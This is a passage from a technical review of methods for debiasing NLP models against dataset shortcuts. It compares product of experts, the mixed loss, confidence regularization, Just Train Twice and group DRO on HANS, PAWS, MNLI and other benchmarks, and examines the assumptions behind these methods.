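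The gain over ordinary training is a safer measure than the score itself. For the mixed loss with a small BERT, the gain is 2.7 points on the first release and 2.6 on the later one, although the scores on the two releases differ by almost 8 points.

### Variation between runs

In the comparison by Utama and colleagues, the differences in HANS score between debiasing with a known shortcut and with an unknown one are 0.6, −0.6 and 1.4 points, which are too small to show that either approach is better. Sanh and colleagues trained ordinary BERT six times and found a standard deviation of 6.2 points on the counterexamples, which make up half of HANS, and 0.6 on the other half. The overall score is the average of the two halves, so its standard deviation must be about 3 points. The average of six runs is then uncertain by about 1.3 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 1.8.

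The 4.7-point gap between the bias experts and the mixed loss is harder to attribute to chance. Ghaddar and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 0.2 points for their 71.2%, although they also note that debiasing methods generally have high variance. They tuned their settings on the challenge sets, which would tend to raise the score a little.

### What the HANS average hides

Two models with the same average score on HANS can behave very differently, so the table reports separate scores for the pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer and the counterexamples where it doesn't.

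| Model | Rule right | Rule wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 |
| Product of experts, known shortcut, Clark and colleagues in 2019 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Product of experts, known shortcut, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* | 96.0 | 33.3 | 64.6 |
| Product of experts, small BERT | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
| Mixed loss, small BERT | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |
| Bias experts | 93.5 | 51.8 | 72.6 |

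Product of experts with a small BERT gains about 30 points on the counterexamples and loses 17 on the other half. Sanh and colleagues report a gain of 24 points in their text, but the scores in their table imply 29.7. The standard deviations are 5.9 and 8.1 points, so a single run could score much higher or lower.

Clark and colleagues' 2019 model, which was designed to counter a known shortcut, moved further in the same direction. Compared with the same ordinary BERT, it gained 44 points on counterexamples and lost 33 where the rule holds. It is less accurate on entailed pairs than on non-entailed ones, so it has come close to treating high overlap as evidence against entailment. Its average is within a point of the small-BERT version's, but the small-BERT version is the better choice when many high-overlap pairs are likely to be real entailments.

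The two known-shortcut rows also differ from each other by 38 points on the counterexamples, because the result depends on how strongly the hand-built model pushes the main model away from the shortcut. Debiasing that knows the shortcut therefore doesn't provide a single standard for comparison.

The bias experts have the best ratio of gain to loss, gaining 25 points and losing 4.6. Sanh and colleagues' model, trained with the same mixed loss, gained 15 points and lost 3.6, so the improvement must come from the weak model. Much of the improvement is on counterexamples in which the hypothesis uses the premise's words in a different order. Accuracy on these is 83.7% with the bias experts and 66.0% with a small BERT and the mixed loss. But the second figure has a standard deviation of 20.2 points, so part of this advantage may be luck.

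All of the models still often wrongly answer "entailment" on counterexamples to the subsequence rule, such as the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" with the hypothesis "The actor danced". Ordinary BERT gets 10.0% of these pairs right, the bias experts 26.4%, and product of experts 35.7% with a small BERT and 42.2% with the 2,000-example model.

Some of the improvement on HANS may not require a better understanding of the sentences. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' second round of training, for instance, worked partly by making BERT less likely to answer "entailment". A useful control would be ordinary BERT with a stricter threshold for answering "entailment", tuned without HANS. The table doesn't include this control, so it's unclear how much of each gain a change of threshold alone would have produced.

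### Quora questions: a closer comparison

QQP offers a better test, because Utama and colleagues appear to have trained both the known-shortcut and the unknown-shortcut models themselves. They report F1 scores for each label. For the duplicate label, F1 combines the share of pairs the model calls duplicates that really are duplicates with the share of real duplicates it finds, and it is high only if both are high. The table gives the scores for product of experts.

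| | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 87.9 | 92.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| Known shortcut | 84.3 | 91.4 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| Unknown shortcut | 77.4 | 87.7 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| Unknown shortcut, annealed | 80.7 | 89.3 | 47.4 | 59.8 |

On non-duplicates in PAWS, the model trained without knowledge of the shortcut gains 52 points, 8 more than the model trained with that knowledge. But it also labels pairs as duplicates much less often, so it loses 4.6 points on the PAWS duplicates, where the known-shortcut model gains 1.6, and 10.5 on the QQP duplicates, where the known-shortcut model loses 3.6.

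Annealing, which weakens the weak model's influence during training, brings the gain on non-duplicates back to about the level of the known-shortcut model. The known-shortcut model is then better in all four columns, so knowing the shortcut does seem to help here. There was no sign of this in the 2,000-example result on HANS, perhaps because QQP has fewer examples that no shortcut solves, so marking too many as shortcut-solvable does more damage there.

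With example reweighting, the version that doesn't know the shortcut looks better. It raises F1 on the PAWS non-duplicates to 69.9, against 51.2 for the known-shortcut version, and Utama and colleagues single out this result as evidence that their approach can be more effective. F1 on duplicates again falls, from 87.9 to 75.7 on QQP and from 48.7 to 43.7 on PAWS. With confidence regularization, the two versions have similar F1 on the PAWS non-duplicates, at 30.9 with the shortcut known and 33.1 without, and neither loses anything on the PAWS duplicates.

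About 31% of the PAWS pairs are duplicates, so a model that always answers "duplicate" gets an F1 of about 48 on duplicates and 0 on non-duplicates. Ordinary BERT is not far from that, with 48.7 and 17.6. A model that always answers "non-duplicate" gets 0 and about 81.

Jeon and colleagues list accuracies of 57.4% for annealed reweighting, 56.3% for annealed product of experts and 58.1% for their own bias experts. Ghaddar and colleagues give 40.0% for known-shortcut confidence regularization. All four scores are higher than ordinary BERT's 33.5% but lower than the roughly 69% a model would get by always answering "non-duplicate". The debiased models have partly unlearned the overlap rule without learning to tell when a change of word order changes the meaning.

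### Comparing with a weak model that sees only the shortcut

Clark and colleagues trained known-shortcut models as an approximate upper bound on the performance of mixed capacity ensembles. The table compares the two on six challenge sets. In the digit images, the shortcut is a coloured background, a coloured patch in one corner or a pattern split between two places.

| Challenge set | No debiasing | Unknown | Known | In-distribution: none | Unknown | Known |
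|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI hard | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 76.9 |
| Visual questions (VQA-CP) | 57.7 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 |
| Animals, most misleading backgrounds | 78.4 | 80.0 | 87.7 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 78.4 |
| Digits, background | 67.8 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
| Digits, patch | 58.5 | 74.3 | 73.0 | 90.3 | 86.7 | 79.7 |
| Digits, split pattern | 88.8 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 91.6 |

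On MNLI hard, which tests for shortcuts in the hypothesis, the unknown-shortcut method achieves 47% of the known-shortcut method's gain. The share is 85% on visual questions and only 17% on the animal dataset. On two of the three datasets of digits, the unknown-shortcut method does better than the known-shortcut one, which was supposed to be an upper bound. This suggests that the known-shortcut method also removes useful information.

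The unknown-shortcut method has higher in-distribution accuracy in every row. On MNLI it loses 1 point, while the known-shortcut model loses 7.4. Clark and colleagues suggest that mixed capacity ensembles may factor out only part of the shortcut, which would explain both the smaller gain and the smaller loss. Tuning on challenge-type data also gave their method some knowledge of the target.

The HANS results show an advantage of not choosing a shortcut in advance. The known-shortcut model above, which was built for the hypothesis, gets 62.2% on HANS, hardly better than ordinary BERT's 61.0%. Clark and colleagues' 2019 model, built for word overlap, gets 67.9%. Mixed capacity ensembles, with the same settings as for MNLI hard, get 64.4%, so they make about half of the gain that comes from knowing that overlap matters. One unknown-shortcut model therefore makes roughly half the possible gain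 on both shortcuts, while a model built for the hypothesis makes the full gain on that shortcut and very little on word overlap.

The evidence from Sanh and colleagues on shortcuts in the hypothesis is weaker. With the mixed loss, they get 77.6% on the matched hard set, against 77.0% for ordinary BERT and 76.8% for a known-shortcut product of experts, and they describe this as surpassing the known-shortcut model. On the mismatched hard set, the mixed loss gets 76.4%, BERT 76.7% and the product of experts 76.8%. The scores on each set are all about the same, and neither kind of debiasing seems to have done much for this shortcut.

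On question answering, the quoted gain from a known-shortcut method is much larger. For SQuAD passages with added distracting sentences, Clark and colleagues' 2019 method raised the score of BiDAF, an older question-answering network, from 42.5 to 57.6 and lowered its ordinary SQuAD score by 2.0 points. The mixed loss raised BERT's score on the same challenge set from 54.0 to 56.8 and lowered its score on ordinary questions by 2.2 points. The main models differ, and BiDAF had more to gain because the distracting sentences were chosen to fool it. Still, BERT with the unknown-shortcut method scored slightly lower than BiDAF, a weaker network, with the known-shortcut method.

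### Group labels and balanced labels

For Just Train Twice, the known-shortcut counterpart is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It needs a group label for every training example. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has 1% of the influence. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = max over groups g of (1 / n_g) · Σ_{in g} ℓ

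Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g and ℓ is the ordinary loss on one example. If the neutral pairs with a negation have the highest average loss, training concentrates on them until another group has a higher one. Liu and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for methods that don't use group labels in training.

| | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
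|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.4 | 67.9 | 92.6 | 57.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 78.6 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 69.9 |

Liu and colleagues report that Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over two image and two text data sets. On the text data sets, it closes 48% of the gap for MNLI and 95% for CivilComments.

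The difference is clearer on MNLI, where Group DRO is 5 points better than Just Train Twice on the worst group and 2.8 points better on average, so its gain on the worst group doesn't come with the usual loss in average performance. This is likely because Group DRO can give extra weight directly to the worst group. Just Train Twice gives it to a list of mistakes that covers about 30% of the training data. The worst group makes up only 2% of that list, so most of the extra weight goes to examples that have nothing to do with negation. The settings for both methods, and for ordinary training, were chosen on validation data with group labels, so Just Train Twice needs group labels for tuning, while Group DRO needs them for both tuning and training.

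On CivilComments, the near tie between Just Train Twice and group DRO may favor Just Train Twice. Liu and colleagues score the models on 16 overlapping groups, toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities. Group DRO can't handle overlapping groups, so they trained it on only four, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. These groups don't distinguish between identities, and group DRO might do better with finer ones.

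Label balancing is a much simpler baseline that gives each label the same total weight, by repeating the examples of the rarer label or counting them more. It requires neither a weak model nor knowledge of the shortcut. Liu and colleagues note that it also does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments. Balancing alone would therefore explain nearly all of the 11.9 points that Just Train Twice gains there.

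Label balancing can't explain the gain on MNLI, whose labels are already balanced. But any data set with unequal labels needs a label-balanced model as a baseline, because otherwise one can't tell whether a weak model detected a shortcut or only the rare label.

Repeatedly choosing the hardest examples works less well than using group labels. CVaR DRO, which chooses examples this way, gets 68.0% accuracy on the worst group in MNLI, almost the same as ordinary training, and 60.5% in CivilComments. Liu and colleagues found that the negation group made up a shrinking share of the examples CVaR DRO chose as MNLI training went on.

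### Transfer to other inference data sets

A challenge set checks for one shortcut, so a model could do well on it and still have become worse in general. Utama and colleagues tested for this by taking the models they had trained on MNLI with confidence regularization and running them, with no further tuning, on four other inference data sets:

- SICK, built to test how the meanings of words combine
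- RTE, three early entailment collections
- the GLUE diagnostic set, which probes particular language skills
- SciTail, made from science questions

The table gives the change in accuracy from ordinary training.

| | Ordinary BERT | Known overlap shortcut | Unknown shortcut | Unknown, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
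| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

The model that targeted word overlap lost accuracy on RTE and the diagnostic set, while both unknown-shortcut models gained on all four datasets, by about 1.1 points on average. Utama and colleagues take this as a sign that dealing with several shortcuts at once generalises better than dealing with one, which fits the worry that removing one shortcut pushes a model towards others. But the gains on RTE and the diagnostic set are about half a point, reported without standard deviations, and more than two thirds of the unannealed model's total gain comes from SICK. The known-shortcut model did best on SciTail. A cautious reading is that confidence regularization with an unknown shortcut doesn't hurt accuracy on other data.

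Sanh and colleagues ran a similar test with product of experts and got different results. They trained on SNLI, an older inference corpus than MNLI, and compared their results with those of *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. The target sets include AddOne, which tests adding an adjective to a noun; DPR, which tests what a pronoun refers to; FN+, which is built from paraphrases; and SPR, which tests the roles that people and things play in an event. The last row is the part of the SNLI test set that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. The table shows the change from each group's own ordinary BERT.

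| | Known shortcut, product of experts | Unknown, product of experts | Unknown, mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddOne | +0.5 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| DPR | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| SPR | +2.6 | +4.6 | +2.2 |
| FN+ | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| SciTail | +3.8 | +4.4 | +3.9 |
| GLUE diagnostic | +0.6 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
| SNLI hard | +1.6 | −3.1 | +0.8 |

Here the known-shortcut model improved on every set, by 1.4 points on average. With an unknown shortcut, product of experts did worse on three sets and showed no change on average. The mixed loss did worse only on the diagnostic set and gained 0.9 points on average. However, Sanh and colleagues chose the weight of its ordinary term separately for each target, using that target's development data, an advantage the models of Utama and colleagues did not have.

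The two experiments differ in training data, loss and weak model, so we can't tell which difference matters. The results are consistent with how much of the training signal each loss keeps. Confidence regularization keeps every example and improved on all four sets, the mixed loss keeps some of the signal and did worse on one of seven, and product of experts discards the most and did worse on three. A weak model that isn't restricted to a named shortcut is more likely to have also learned something useful, and a loss that removes everything it learned can make the main model worse on data where no shortcut was involved.

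## What the methods assume about shortcuts, and when that fails

None of these methods needs a description of the shortcut, but they all need shortcuts to behave in a certain way. They rest on four premises:

1. Shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended features, meaning the evidence a person would use to do the task. (Papers also call these core features.)
2. The weak model learns little besides the shortcut.
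3. Without debiasing, the main model would use the same shortcut as the weak model.
4. The training data contain counterexamples, and labelling errors don't outnumber them among the weak model's confident mistakes.

### Shortcuts are easier to learn than the task

Clark and colleagues defend this premise with the intuition that answering a question about an image requires a model to consider the question, the image and how they relate, so a model too simple to do that is probably using a shortcut. They concede that the premise isn't guaranteed to hold for every shortcut, but say it commonly holds for the ones researchers have found.

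Research on which features networks prefer supports a weaker version of this assumption. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that image models sometimes relied on a feature linearly related to the label instead of a more predictive but nonlinear one. For language, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) cites a similar result, that pretrained models tend to generalise from the features a small classifier can most easily extract from their internal representations. These findings don't imply that the easier feature is the wrong one. In five of the ten sentiment and toxicity tasks measured in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), the shortcut took more bits to extract than the intended feature, up to 5.6 times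 as many.

How reliable the shortcut is matters as well as how easy it is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives an exact condition for a linear model with two input features. If the shortcut has strength β_s and matches the label in a share α of the examples, and the intended feature has strength β_c and always matches, the shortcut dominates early training when

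β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right minus the share on which it is wrong. The shares are subtracted because the two groups pull the model's weight in opposite directions. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended feature, and one that is right 70% of the time more than 2.5 times as strong. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that gradient descent's preference for simple solutions can reveal shortcuts early in training. The method built on that proof needs no validation data with group labels, but the proof covers only shortcuts that are simpler than the intended feature.

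A weak model could miss a shortcut that takes more capacity to learn. Suppose annotators writing contradictions for an inference data set usually switched the voice, turning active premises into passive hypotheses and the reverse, while the other hypotheses kept the premise's voice. Neither sentence's voice predicts the label alone, so a model has to compare the two. A bag-of-words model would learn nothing from this pattern and give each label about the same probability. Product of experts would then train the main model almost exactly as ordinary training does, and BERT-base, which can represent the voice of both sentences, could learn the shortcut.

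Clark and colleagues reply that complex shortcuts should matter less, because models are less prone to fit them. This is plausible for a small data set, but which rule a model prefers depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains this by treating learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description is a rule plus a list of corrections, and only the list grows with the data. The table compares the descriptions for three invented rules in a task with two equally common labels. A simple shortcut takes 100 bits to state and is right 90% of the time, a complex shortcut takes 2,000 bits and is right 97% of the time, and the intended rule takes 10,000 bits and is always right.

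| Training examples | Simple shortcut | Complex shortcut | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 bits | 2,400 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 20,000 | 9,500 bits | 5,900 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 47,000 bits | 21,400 bits | 10,000 bits |

A learner that follows this principle uses the simple shortcut when trained on 2,000 examples and the complex one when trained on 20,000. A weak model trained on 2,000 examples would therefore identify the wrong shortcut for a main model trained on 20,000. Real networks only approximate the principle, though the paper reports that it predicts their behaviour on partly synthetic data sets.

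Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested the defenders' reply by varying the shortcut's complexity. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The label is a function of the values at one set of positions, such as their product. The shortcut is a function of the same type, computed from another set of positions, and it agrees with the label in a chosen share of the examples. Products of more values are harder to learn. Simpler shortcuts slowed the learning of the intended feature more, as the defenders would expect. But a shortcut nearly as complex as the intended feature still slowed it, and slower learning meant worse results when the data were limited.

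Qiu and colleagues also found that networks don't always learn the shortcut before the task. With "staircase" functions, which a network learns one step at a time, it learned the early steps of the shortcut and of the intended feature together. A model stopped at that point gets some examples wrong because the shortcut misleads it and others because it has only half learned the task. They conclude that methods relying on early errors can fail completely in such cases, and they list Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and the 2,000-example approach among those that assume the shortcut is learned first. Their networks are small and their data artificial. By contrast, the planted digits that BERT followed at the start of training are an exceptionally easy shortcut.

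The premise also fails when the easy feature is the right one. In sentiment classification, "dreadful" is good evidence that a film review is negative. Suppose the training data and the weak model both give "negative" a probability of 0.99 for the review "The film was dreadful". Under product of experts, the ideal main model's probabilities are proportional to the data's probabilities divided by the weak model's, so it would give both labels 0.5. If the weak model were slightly over-confident and gave "negative" 0.995, the main model would favour "positive" two to one. Clark and colleagues allow for useful simple patterns by keeping the weak model at test time to rule out very unlikely answers. With only two labels, however, ruling out one leaves only the other, so the weak model determines the prediction.

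### The weak model learns little besides the shortcut

If this premise held, adding any ordinary training to product of experts would bring back some of the shortcut and make the main model less robust. That happened on HANS, but not on SQuAD, the question-answering data set. Sanh and colleagues tested their models on SQuAD passages with misleading sentences, called distractors, added to them. One set of distractors was chosen to fool an ensemble of BiDAF networks, and the other was made without reference to any model. The scores are F1, which here measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer.

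| | SQuAD | Distractors chosen to fool BiDAF | Distractors made without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT-base | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Small BERT, the weak model | 41.1 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| Product of experts | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| Mixed loss | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

Product of experts alone lowered the score on ordinary questions by 5.6 points and hardly changed the adversarial scores. Adding the ordinary loss term recovered most of that drop and raised both adversarial scores.

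The weak model's scores fit Sanh and colleagues' explanation that it learned useful things here as well as shortcuts. Its score of 41.1 is far above guessing, since a passage contains many possible answers, and probably reflects some real skill at matching questions to text. It loses 61% of its score on the distractors chosen to fool BiDAF, compared with 39% for BERT-base, so it does rely more on whatever those distractors exploit. The mixed loss gains only 2 to 3 points, and the paper gives no standard deviations for these gains.

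When a weak model learns more than shortcuts, the harm it does depends on how much more the main model can learn. He and colleagues used a bag-of-words classifier as the weak model, which reached 81.2% accuracy on SNLI and 66.1% on MNLI. They point out that it captures a range of possible meanings, so its accuracy doesn't come from shortcuts alone. They used it to train three main models, including Decomposable Attention, which compares words without regard to their order, and ESIM, a recurrent network that reads them in order.

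| Main model | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, debiased | MNLI, ordinary | MNLI, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 85.3 | 62.6 | 72.2 | 56.3 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 62.3 | 78.1 | 68.8 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 |

Decomposable Attention is nearly a bag-of-words model itself, so little remains for it to learn once the loss discourages the patterns the weak model has learned. BERT can still use word order and its pretraining, and it lost only 2.4 points on MNLI.

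BERT's results also provide the best defense of these methods. On the HANS pairs that test the broadest version of the overlap rule, the same weak model raised BERT's F1 from 7.8 to 75.2 for non-entailed pairs and from 67.2 to 80.8 for entailed pairs. A weak model that captures more than the shortcut can therefore still be worth using if the main model is much more capable. This defense has a limit, because BERT-base fell to 28% on MNLI when the weak model had 41.4 million parameters.

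### The main model would use the same shortcut

Reducing an example's influence makes sense only if the main model would otherwise learn the shortcut from it. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, checked whether an ordinary BERT-base relies on the same words as a weak model. On MNLI and FEVER, they tested two weak models, a BERT that sees only the hypothesis or claim and the small BERT of Sanh and colleagues. They examined only the "easy" examples, which both the weak and the main model got right.

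For each example, one token (a word or part of a word) was removed at a time, and the drop in each model's raw score for the correct label was recorded. The cosine similarity of the two models' lists of drops is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. In one MNLI example, the weak model relied mostly on "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT-base also used the word "worked" in both sentences. If removing these three words in turn lowered the weak model's score by 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1 and BERT-base's by 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the similarity would be 0.60.

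To interpret the cosine similarity, two people looked at the lists for 1,000 examples, 250 for each pairing of data set and weak model, and judged whether the models had used similar evidence. They agreed on 87.5% to 90% of the examples that both judged. Given one pair of lists that they called similar and one that they called different, the similar pair had the higher cosine similarity at least 92.5% of the time. Amirkhani and Pilehvar then used the judgements to set a threshold and applied it to all the easy examples.

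| Data set and weak model | Easy examples | Share of validation data | Easy examples with different evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, hypothesis only | 5,381 | 54.8% | 32.0% |
| MNLI, small BERT | 6,090 | 62.0% | 32.4% |
| FEVER, claim only | 12,627 | 63.1% | about a third |
| FEVER, small BERT | 13,328 | 66.6% | close to half |

With the small BERT, the examples with different evidence make up about 20% of the validation data on MNLI and about a third on FEVER. If the training data are similar, debiasing reduces the influence of many examples from which the main model wasn't learning the weak model's shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar call this an unnecessary waste of training data and suggest that it also explains why the small BERT works less well on FEVER than a claim-only model.

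How far the weak model and BERT-base rely on different cues depends on the label. On FEVER, supported claims make up a large share of the examples where the two models' cues differ, and refuted claims make up the smallest share. For refuted claims, BERT-base relies heavily on the same cues as the weak model. One proposal is therefore to reduce the weight of supported claims less.

They caution that different evidence isn't necessarily good evidence, because BERT-base may be using another shortcut, which weakens the case against the premise. The comparison also has two limits. It counts an example as easy even if the weak model is barely right, whereas the debiasing losses remove most of an example's influence only when the weak model is confident. It also uses a fully trained BERT-base, but when shortcuts were planted in the data, BERT relied on them early in training and less later. The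 model may therefore have learned a shortcut from an example early on, even if it uses good evidence on that example once trained.

Pretraining is one reason why a main model might not adopt the shortcut. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) considers a sentence with one word that is a shortcut and another that determines the label. During pretraining, BERT learns to predict hidden words from their context. When the shortcut word is hidden, BERT has to predict it from the other word, so the features it later extracts at the shortcut's position partly reflect the word that determines the label. This could make a pretrained model more robust without debiasing. The effect can't be complete, because ordinary BERT gets only 26.7% of the HANS counterexamples right.

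In these methods' defense, the weak and main models used similar evidence on about two thirds of the easy MNLI examples. Down-weighting the rest loses training signal, though the mixed loss and confidence regularization recover part of it. But none of the losses depends on which evidence the main model uses, so they can't exempt the examples that Amirkhani and Pilehvar identified from down-weighting.

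### Counterexamples exist and are not labelling errors

Sanh and colleagues' planted-digit test on 20,000 MNLI examples shows how much debiasing depends on the number of counterexamples. Every example whose digit indicates the wrong label is a counterexample, so the digit's reliability determines how many there are.

The table also gives a rough measure of how much training signal product of experts leaves for the main model. This is the sum of the gradients on the correct label's score at the start of training, relative to ordinary training. The calculation assumes a weak model that reads only the digit and whose confidence exactly matches the digit's reliability.

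| Digit right | Counterexamples | Training signal left |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8,000 | 84% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 28% |
| 99% | 200 | 3% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The bottom rows show why product of experts failed when the digit was almost always right, a setting Sanh and colleagues call a "few-shot regime". When the digit is right 100% of the time, a weak model that uses it is always right and certain, so the main model's gradient vanishes.

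He and colleagues describe the same limit. When the shortcut is perfect, nothing in the data distinguishes it from the features that generalise, so ordinary training does not discourage its use and debiased training has nothing to learn from. They conclude that debiasing then requires more information, such as newly collected or altered examples. They ran their test on SNLI, which has 549,367 training examples, by planting a word that gave the correct label with a set probability and a random label otherwise. At a probability of 0.9, the accuracy of ordinary models fell by about 20%, whereas models debiased with a hypothesis-only classifier lost at most about 5% at any setting. At 0.9, SNLI still has about 36,600 counterexamples, 18 times as many as there are in the 20,000 MNLI examples when the digit is right 90% of the time. The number of counterexamples seems to matter as well as their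 share, though the two experiments also used different weak models.

A few counterexamples can be enough in a large data set. By McCoy and colleagues' count, MNLI has only 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule, yet product of experts with a small BERT raised accuracy on the HANS counterexamples by about 30 points. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a similar result for images made of two halves, one showing a simple shortcut and the other the object to recognise. When the shortcut always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. When it matched in 99% or 95% of the training images, networks learned to recognise the object even with ordinary training.

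Debiasing methods also have to distinguish counterexamples from labelling errors, which gets harder as the shortcut becomes more accurate. Suppose that annotators mislabelled 2% of the 20,000 examples and that the digit depends on the true label, not the marked one. A mislabelled example then looks like a counterexample, because the digit disagrees with the marked label. If the digit matches the true label 90% of the time, there are 2,000 counterexamples and about 400 errors. At 99%, there are 200 counterexamples and still about 400 errors, so about two thirds of the weak model's confident mistakes would teach the main model wrong labels. Removing outliers, as Chen and colleagues did for Just Train Twice, helps only if the mislabelled examples look unusual.

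### When the main model switches to another shortcut

Even a perfect weak model doesn't guarantee that the main model learns the task. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six two-label tasks, planted two shortcuts in each, and debiased BERT against only one of the two shortcuts. Three tasks use pairs of number sequences. The model must decide which sequence starts with the larger number, which has the larger sum over its first five numbers, or whether either of those sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three use sentences and test whether the model can recognise synonyms, resolve "and" and "or", or work out whom a pronoun refers to.

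In the number tasks, the targeted shortcut is an added symbol, 1 for one label and 2 for the other. The hidden shortcut is a match between the two sequences, in the last position for one label and the second-last for the other. The table shows how often the model's predictions agree with each shortcut (50% means no influence) and how accurate the model is on examples with neither shortcut. "Before" means ordinary training, and "after" means training with example reweighting. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

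| Task | Targeted, before | Targeted, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 98.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 | 59.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Larger sum | 97.8 | 49.9 | 60.6 | 90.4 | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| Divisibility | 97.9 | 50.1 | 68.7 | 99.5 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Synonyms | 90.2 | 48.6 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| "And" and "or" | 84.7 | 49.2 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
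| Pronouns | 92.4 | 47.4 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |

Reweighting removed the targeted shortcut in every task, so a challenge set for that shortcut would have shown a clear success. But the model relied more on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks, and almost completely on it in three. Accuracy without shortcuts barely changed. Product of experts had similar results. Confidence regularization slightly reduced reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks, though Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase in reliance as consistent.

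In a further test, the hidden shortcut was removed from the data to see whether the model would then learn the task. The model learned the larger-number task, and reweighting raised accuracy on that task from 86.7% to 95.5%. On divisibility and pronouns, accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% with every method. Debiasing can therefore help a model that uses a shortcut on a task it is able to learn, but not a model that is unable to learn the task.

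As label noise increased on the synonym task, models trained with reweighting or product of experts relied more on the hidden shortcut, while models trained normally or with confidence regularization relied more on the targeted one.

The experiment models known-shortcut debiasing more closely, because its weak model was given only the targeted shortcut. A weak model trained on the whole input might learn both shortcuts, and a small BERT easily learns to use matching words. Ravichander and colleagues respond that the targeted shortcut can also represent all the patterns that a shallow model detects. Under that interpretation, the hidden shortcut would have to be one that the weak model misses, like the switched voice in the earlier example. Their conclusions held when they replaced BERT with DeBERTa-large, a later and larger model, but the tasks are artificial and contain at most two shortcuts.

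### Why the training data can't identify the shortcut

Each of these failures could be a problem with a particular method. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that the difficulty is more general. Their example has a label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, all of which are 0 or 1. The training data mix two sources in equal parts, and nobody has recorded which example came from which source. There are two possible accounts of how the data arose:

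- X₁ is the intended feature and matches the label 75% of the time in both sources. X₂ is a shortcut that matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- X₂ is the intended feature and matches the label 85% of the time in both sources. X₁ is a shortcut that matches it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

Averaged over the two sources, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ 85% under both accounts. The features are independent given the label, so the combinations also have the same frequencies:

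| Features that match the label | Calculation | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 · 0.85 | 63.75% |
| Only X₁ | 0.75 · 0.15 | 11.25% |
| Only X₂ | 0.25 · 0.85 | 21.25% |
| Neither | 0.25 · 0.15 | 3.75% |

The two accounts produce the same data, so no algorithm given only the inputs and labels can tell them apart, however many examples it gets. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture in which the shortcut is related to the label, a different choice of intended features, overlapping with the shortcut, would generate the same distribution.

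They also turned the example into two sets of coloured digits. In the first, shape is the intended feature and colour is the shortcut, and in the second the roles are reversed. The shortcut matches the label in only 10% of the test images, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy. EIIL uses an ordinarily trained model to infer groups of examples, then looks for features that predict equally well in each group. IRM (invariant risk minimization) also looks for such features, but uses the true sources as the groups.

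| Method | Shape intended | Colour intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, with the true sources | 66.4 | 84.7 |
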